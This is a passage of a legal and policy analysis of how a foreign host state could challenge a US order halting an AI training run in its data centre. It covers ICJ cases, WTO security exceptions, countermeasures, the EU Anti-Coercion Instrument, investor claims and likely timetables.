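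Iran's other case, about the sanctions restored in 2018, is closer to a halt order because many of those sanctions target companies outside both countries. The United States objected that such measures did not concern trade between the two parties. Desierto (2021) reports in *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* that the Court rejected all the US preliminary objections, so the case could proceed.

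A host state would mainly want provisional measures, the ICJ's equivalent of an interim injunction. In the 2018 sanctions case, Iran got an order covering medicine, food and aircraft safety in about eleven weeks. On the day of the order, the United States announced that it would end the treaty. When Germany asked the Court in 1999 to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German national, the judges issued an order within a day, but Arizona executed him anyway.

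The Court later held that such orders are binding, but the US Supreme Court decided in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts need not automatically enforce ICJ judgments. The UN Security Council could try to enforce them, but the United States has a veto there.

Provisional measures require a risk of irreparable harm, and in a dispute over dangerous training each government would claim that the other was creating that risk. The judges would probably hesitate to order that training of an untested model resume. They might be more willing to order both governments to preserve the partly trained model and its data until the case was decided, so that the run could be resumed later.

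States without a treaty could seek an advisory opinion from the Court. The UN General Assembly can vote to ask the Court a legal question, and the United States cannot veto the request. The Assembly has condemned the US embargo on Cuba almost every year since 1992, partly because of its effects on companies elsewhere, so a general question about regulating foreign companies through their owners might win a majority. The opinion would not be binding. The Court took seven months to answer the Assembly's question about Israel's wall in the West Bank and more than two years to answer one about climate change. Ruys and Ryngaert discuss both advisory opinions and the economic cooperation agreements that the United States signed with European countries after the Second World War as ways around treaty security clauses.

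### The World Trade Organization

In May 1996, two months after the Helms-Burton Act became law, the EU complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the act and other parts of the Cuba embargo broke American commitments on trade in goods and services. The United States said that the dispute was about foreign policy and security, which trade judges should not decide. The WTO set up a panel that November, but the EU suspended the case in April 1997 to negotiate. The panel's authority lapsed a year later without a ruling, which left open whether trade law limits control-based jurisdiction.

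WTO rules suit a dispute over chips better than one over training. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) broadly prohibits restrictions on exports of goods, so blocking chip exports to the host state would breach it unless an exception applied. Training is a service performed in the host state, and the WTO's services agreement mostly limits how a country treats foreign services entering its own market. The host state could argue that the halt order keeps a local company from selling computing to California, but this argument would help only if the United States had promised to admit that kind of service.

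The United States would then invoke the security exception in GATT Article XXI or its counterpart for services. The exception lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security, wording that gives the state more discretion than the treaty in Iran's case did. But the action must also concern nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or be taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies.

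WTO panels have disagreed since 2019:

| Dispute | Panel's finding on the security exception |
|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia, over transit (2019) | Panels can review whether an emergency exists. One did, and Russia won. |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia, over broadcasting piracy (2020) | An emergency existed, but it did not justify Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates. |
| China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye against the United States, over metal tariffs (2022) | Excess steel and aluminium capacity was not an emergency in international relations. |
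| Hong Kong against the United States, over labels of origin (2022) | Events in Hong Kong were not serious enough to count as an emergency in US relations with it. |

These reports would help a friendly host state, because an alarming test result in a Finnish data centre need not cause a crisis between Finland and the United States. US lawyers could answer that a model able to help build biological weapons is an emergency for everyone. They could also use a separate exception for measures needed to protect human life, which fits a safety order more naturally. A Gulf host would be in an awkward position because Saudi Arabia and the UAE both relied on the security exception in their disputes with Qatar.

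A favourable panel report might still have no effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the report from becoming binding by appealing it. The United States did this in the cases on metal tariffs and labels of origin. More than four years passed between its first steel tariffs and the panel reports.

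Since 2021, EU law has partly addressed this problem by letting the EU retaliate when it wins before a panel and the other side appeals in this way without agreeing to arbitration. A Gulf state could adopt a similar law, but it would have to justify retaliating without WTO authorisation.

### Protest and negotiation

The easiest response is a written protest, which a foreign ministry can send on the day of the order. It would protect the host state's position, though it would not stop the order. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state can lose a claim if its conduct shows that it has accepted the claim's lapse.

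Protest can also lead to an exemption. In May 1998 the EU and the United States settled their dispute over Helms-Burton and the Iran and Libya sanctions without a ruling on jurisdiction. The US government waived sanctions on a gas project in Iran led by the French company Total, and it promised to keep suspending the part of Helms-Burton that let Americans sue foreign companies. It also promised to ask Congress for power to waive the act's visa bans. In return, the EU agreed to discourage future investment in property that a foreign government had seized illegally.

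Congress never passed the waiver for visa bans. Presidents did suspend the lawsuits for about two decades, which gave European companies practical relief based on a promise that Congress had not written into law. The Trump administration allowed the lawsuits from 2 May 2019, and several are now pending in American courts, according to a chapter in a 2024 handbook edited by Ruys and Ryngaert.

A settlement over AI could trade an exemption for oversight in the same way. The United States might let a run continue if the host state agreed to joint testing and tighter security for the model's weights. The host state should ask for notice before any future halt order, because a later president could withdraw the exemption within hours.

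### Countermeasures

If negotiation fails, the host state could take countermeasures, meaning acts that would normally break its obligations to the United States but are lawful as a response to an earlier American breach. The European Union accepts the International Law Commission's articles as a statement of the customary rules. Under those articles, the host state must meet these conditions:

- The United States has actually breached an obligation to the host state.
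- The host state has asked it to stop, announced the countermeasures and offered to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights first.
- The response is proportionate to the injury and aims to end the breach or obtain reparation, not to punish.
- The host state can reverse the effects as far as possible and ends the measures once the United States complies.
- The measures do not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

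The hardest condition to meet is the existence of a breach. A state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if a tribunal later decided that the halt order was lawful, the host state would itself have broken the law. That risk is serious because the customary rule on control-based jurisdiction is so unsettled. A host state would have a much stronger case that a breach had occurred if American officials had deleted files on its territory.

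The United States has used countermeasures itself. In 1978 French police stopped passengers from leaving a Pan Am plane in Paris after the airline switched to a smaller aircraft in London against French wishes. In response, US officials prepared to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal found that the planned ban was not clearly disproportionate, even though the two governments were still arguing over what their aviation agreement meant. A host state could cite the award if Washington denied that states may take countermeasures before a court has ruled.

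Governments often do not need countermeasures. Unless a treaty forbids it, a government can lawfully stop buying American software, deny visas to US officials or give its next data-centre contract to a French company. The main constraint on a Gulf state is practical, since the United States could respond to any of these steps by withholding chips.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

An EU member state cannot impose retaliatory tariffs alone, because trade policy belongs to the EU. Since December 2023, the EU has had a dedicated procedure for responding to economic pressure on itself or a member state. *Europe and US Need a Plan for Economic Friendly Fire* (Hlaváček, 2026) lists possible responses, including tariffs, limits on investment and services, and exclusion from public contracts and capital markets. Hlaváček stresses that the test is the same for allies and adversaries.

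The procedure has several steps, each with a normal time limit:

| Step | Who acts | Normal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | Commission | 4 months |
| Decide whether it is economic coercion | Council, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Negotiate, and assess whether a response is needed | Commission | 6 months |
| Adopt response measures and let them take effect | Commission, with a committee of member states | 3 months before they apply |

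If every step took its full time, a response would apply about fifteen months after the examination began. Officials can move faster, and the regulation lets the Commission skip the final warning to the other country in justified cases. But nothing in the regulation would suspend a halt order while the EU deliberated.

Most halt orders fit the instrument's definition of coercion poorly. The definition covers a country that restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to influence a decision by the EU or a member state. An order to a Finnish subsidiary is meant to change the company's conduct, and the Finnish government may not have done anything that Washington wants it to reverse. The definition would fit better if Finland had ordered the run to continue and US officials threatened to withhold chips until Finland withdrew that order.

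The Commission and Council must also consider whether the other country has an internationally recognised legitimate concern, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. The regulation lists international peace and security as one such concern. A halt order that was backed by strong evidence and followed an American request for joint supervision would therefore look much less like coercion than a sudden order meant to protect a US company's lead.

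The EU objects to the American control test but included a form of it here. Restrictions on investment or services can cover companies established in the EU that people from the offending country own or control, where this is needed to prevent evasion. The EU could therefore treat an American-owned Irish company as American when it retaliates. These restrictions apply to business inside the EU, so the EU would not be claiming power over conduct abroad, but US lawyers would surely cite the provision in defense of the American test.

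The EU had not used the instrument by early October 2026, according to China.com's *欧盟新贸易武器剑指中国* (2026). The EU came closest to using it against the United States that January, when President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries to obtain Greenland. Some EU capitals were considering it, Hajdari (2026) reported, but most of the 27 governments were still sceptical, according to the Associated Press (2026). Ignacio García Bercero, a former EU trade negotiator, told DW that the threat was "the clearest possible case of coercion". Trump withdrew the threat, and the Commission kept a separate package of retaliatory tariffs suspended, according to To Vima's *EU to extend suspension of 109b trade retaliation against U.S*.

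The Council vote is the main obstacle. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, by the European trade policy institute GTPO, examined 27 episodes of pressure on member states since 2016. Even the broadest episode directly affected only seven states, and a qualified majority needs at least fifteen. A halt order against one data centre would probably affect only one state. The paper proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred and that member states control the response. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, doubt that new powers are the answer to coercion, because they think Europe already has the tool but lacks the political agreement to use it.

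### Claims by the American owner

A host state that takes over a subsidiary to keep production going may face an international claim. Treaties usually allow a state to expropriate foreign property only for a public purpose, without discrimination, through a fair process and with compensation. Even a takeover that leaves the parent its shares, like the Dutch intervention in Nexperia, resembles expropriation more the longer the parent goes without control or income.

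The ICJ has already heard a case about a state requisitioning an American-owned factory to prevent its closure. In 1968 the US company Raytheon decided to close ELSI, its loss-making electronics subsidiary in Palermo, and began dismissing the workers. The mayor requisitioned the plant for six months. An Italian official later ruled the requisition unlawful under Italian law, and the United States brought a claim under its friendship treaty with Italy. In 1989 a chamber of the ICJ rejected the claim by four votes to one. It thought ELSI was probably heading for insolvency anyway, and held that an act can be unlawful under local law without being arbitrary under the treaty.

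If a valid US order had already barred the parent from continuing the training run, a host state could similarly argue that the run had little value to the parent when the state intervened. That argument would not cover the building or the chips, which the parent could have rented to someone else. It would also fail if the host state took the model and gave it to a local competitor.

Whether the parent can sue for itself depends on treaties. The United States has investment treaties with several EU members, including Poland and Estonia, that allow arbitration. It has no such treaty with Germany, France or the Netherlands, and does not appear to have one with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. A developer can often get treaty protection by holding its subsidiary through a company in a third country, such as Britain, which has had an investment treaty with the UAE since the 1990s. The parent would then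 benefit from the incorporation test, which the US government wanted to disregard.

The host state could not safely defend such a claim by arguing that it was retaliating against the United States. Mexico tried this defence after it taxed soft drinks made with corn syrup in response to alleged US breaches of the sugar terms in their trade agreement. American-owned syrup producers brought three cases and won more than $160 million in total. Two of the tribunals held that a countermeasure against the United States could not excuse a breach of duties owed to investors. The other accepted that it might, but found that Mexico had not met the conditions.

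### Legal timetables and a training run

The table compares an EU member state that has a friendship treaty, such as Germany or the Netherlands, with a Gulf host state, such as the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The times are estimates based on past cases.

| Host | Forum or response | Legal basis | Main obstacle | Likely time | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU member | ICJ lawsuit | Friendship treaty | Security clause, and fitting the order into the treaty | Days to three months for an interim order, about seven years for a judgment | Order to stop the breach; compensation |
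| Gulf host | ICJ lawsuit | Special agreement | US consent | No case without consent | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Either | Advisory opinion | General Assembly request | Winning the vote; the opinion is not binding | Seven months to over two years | Authority to cite in later disputes |
| EU member, through the EU | WTO | Goods and services agreements | Security exception and blocked appeals | Two to four years or more | Retaliation under the EU's 2021 law |
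| Gulf host | WTO | The same agreements | The same, and dependence on US chips | Two to four years or more | A panel report that the United States can block |
| EU member, through the EU | Anti-Coercion Instrument | Regulation 2023/2675 | Council majority | Up to about fifteen months | Tariffs and other restrictions |
| Gulf host | Countermeasures | Customary law | Proving a breach; US retaliation | Days to weeks | Bargaining power |

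A large training run lasts weeks or months, and a ninety-day pause could end before the Commission finished its examination. A request to the ICJ for an interim order is the only legal procedure that could plausibly produce a result in time, and a Gulf host has no evident way to make one. Talks could succeed within days, especially if the host state offered supervision that addressed the American concern.

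A slow claim could still be worth bringing if more halt orders were likely. Developers plan data centres over several years, and a ruling on one order would affect where they build and what conditions host governments accept on their chips. The ruling would do little for the halted run, because by then the chips might be obsolete and the model overtaken.
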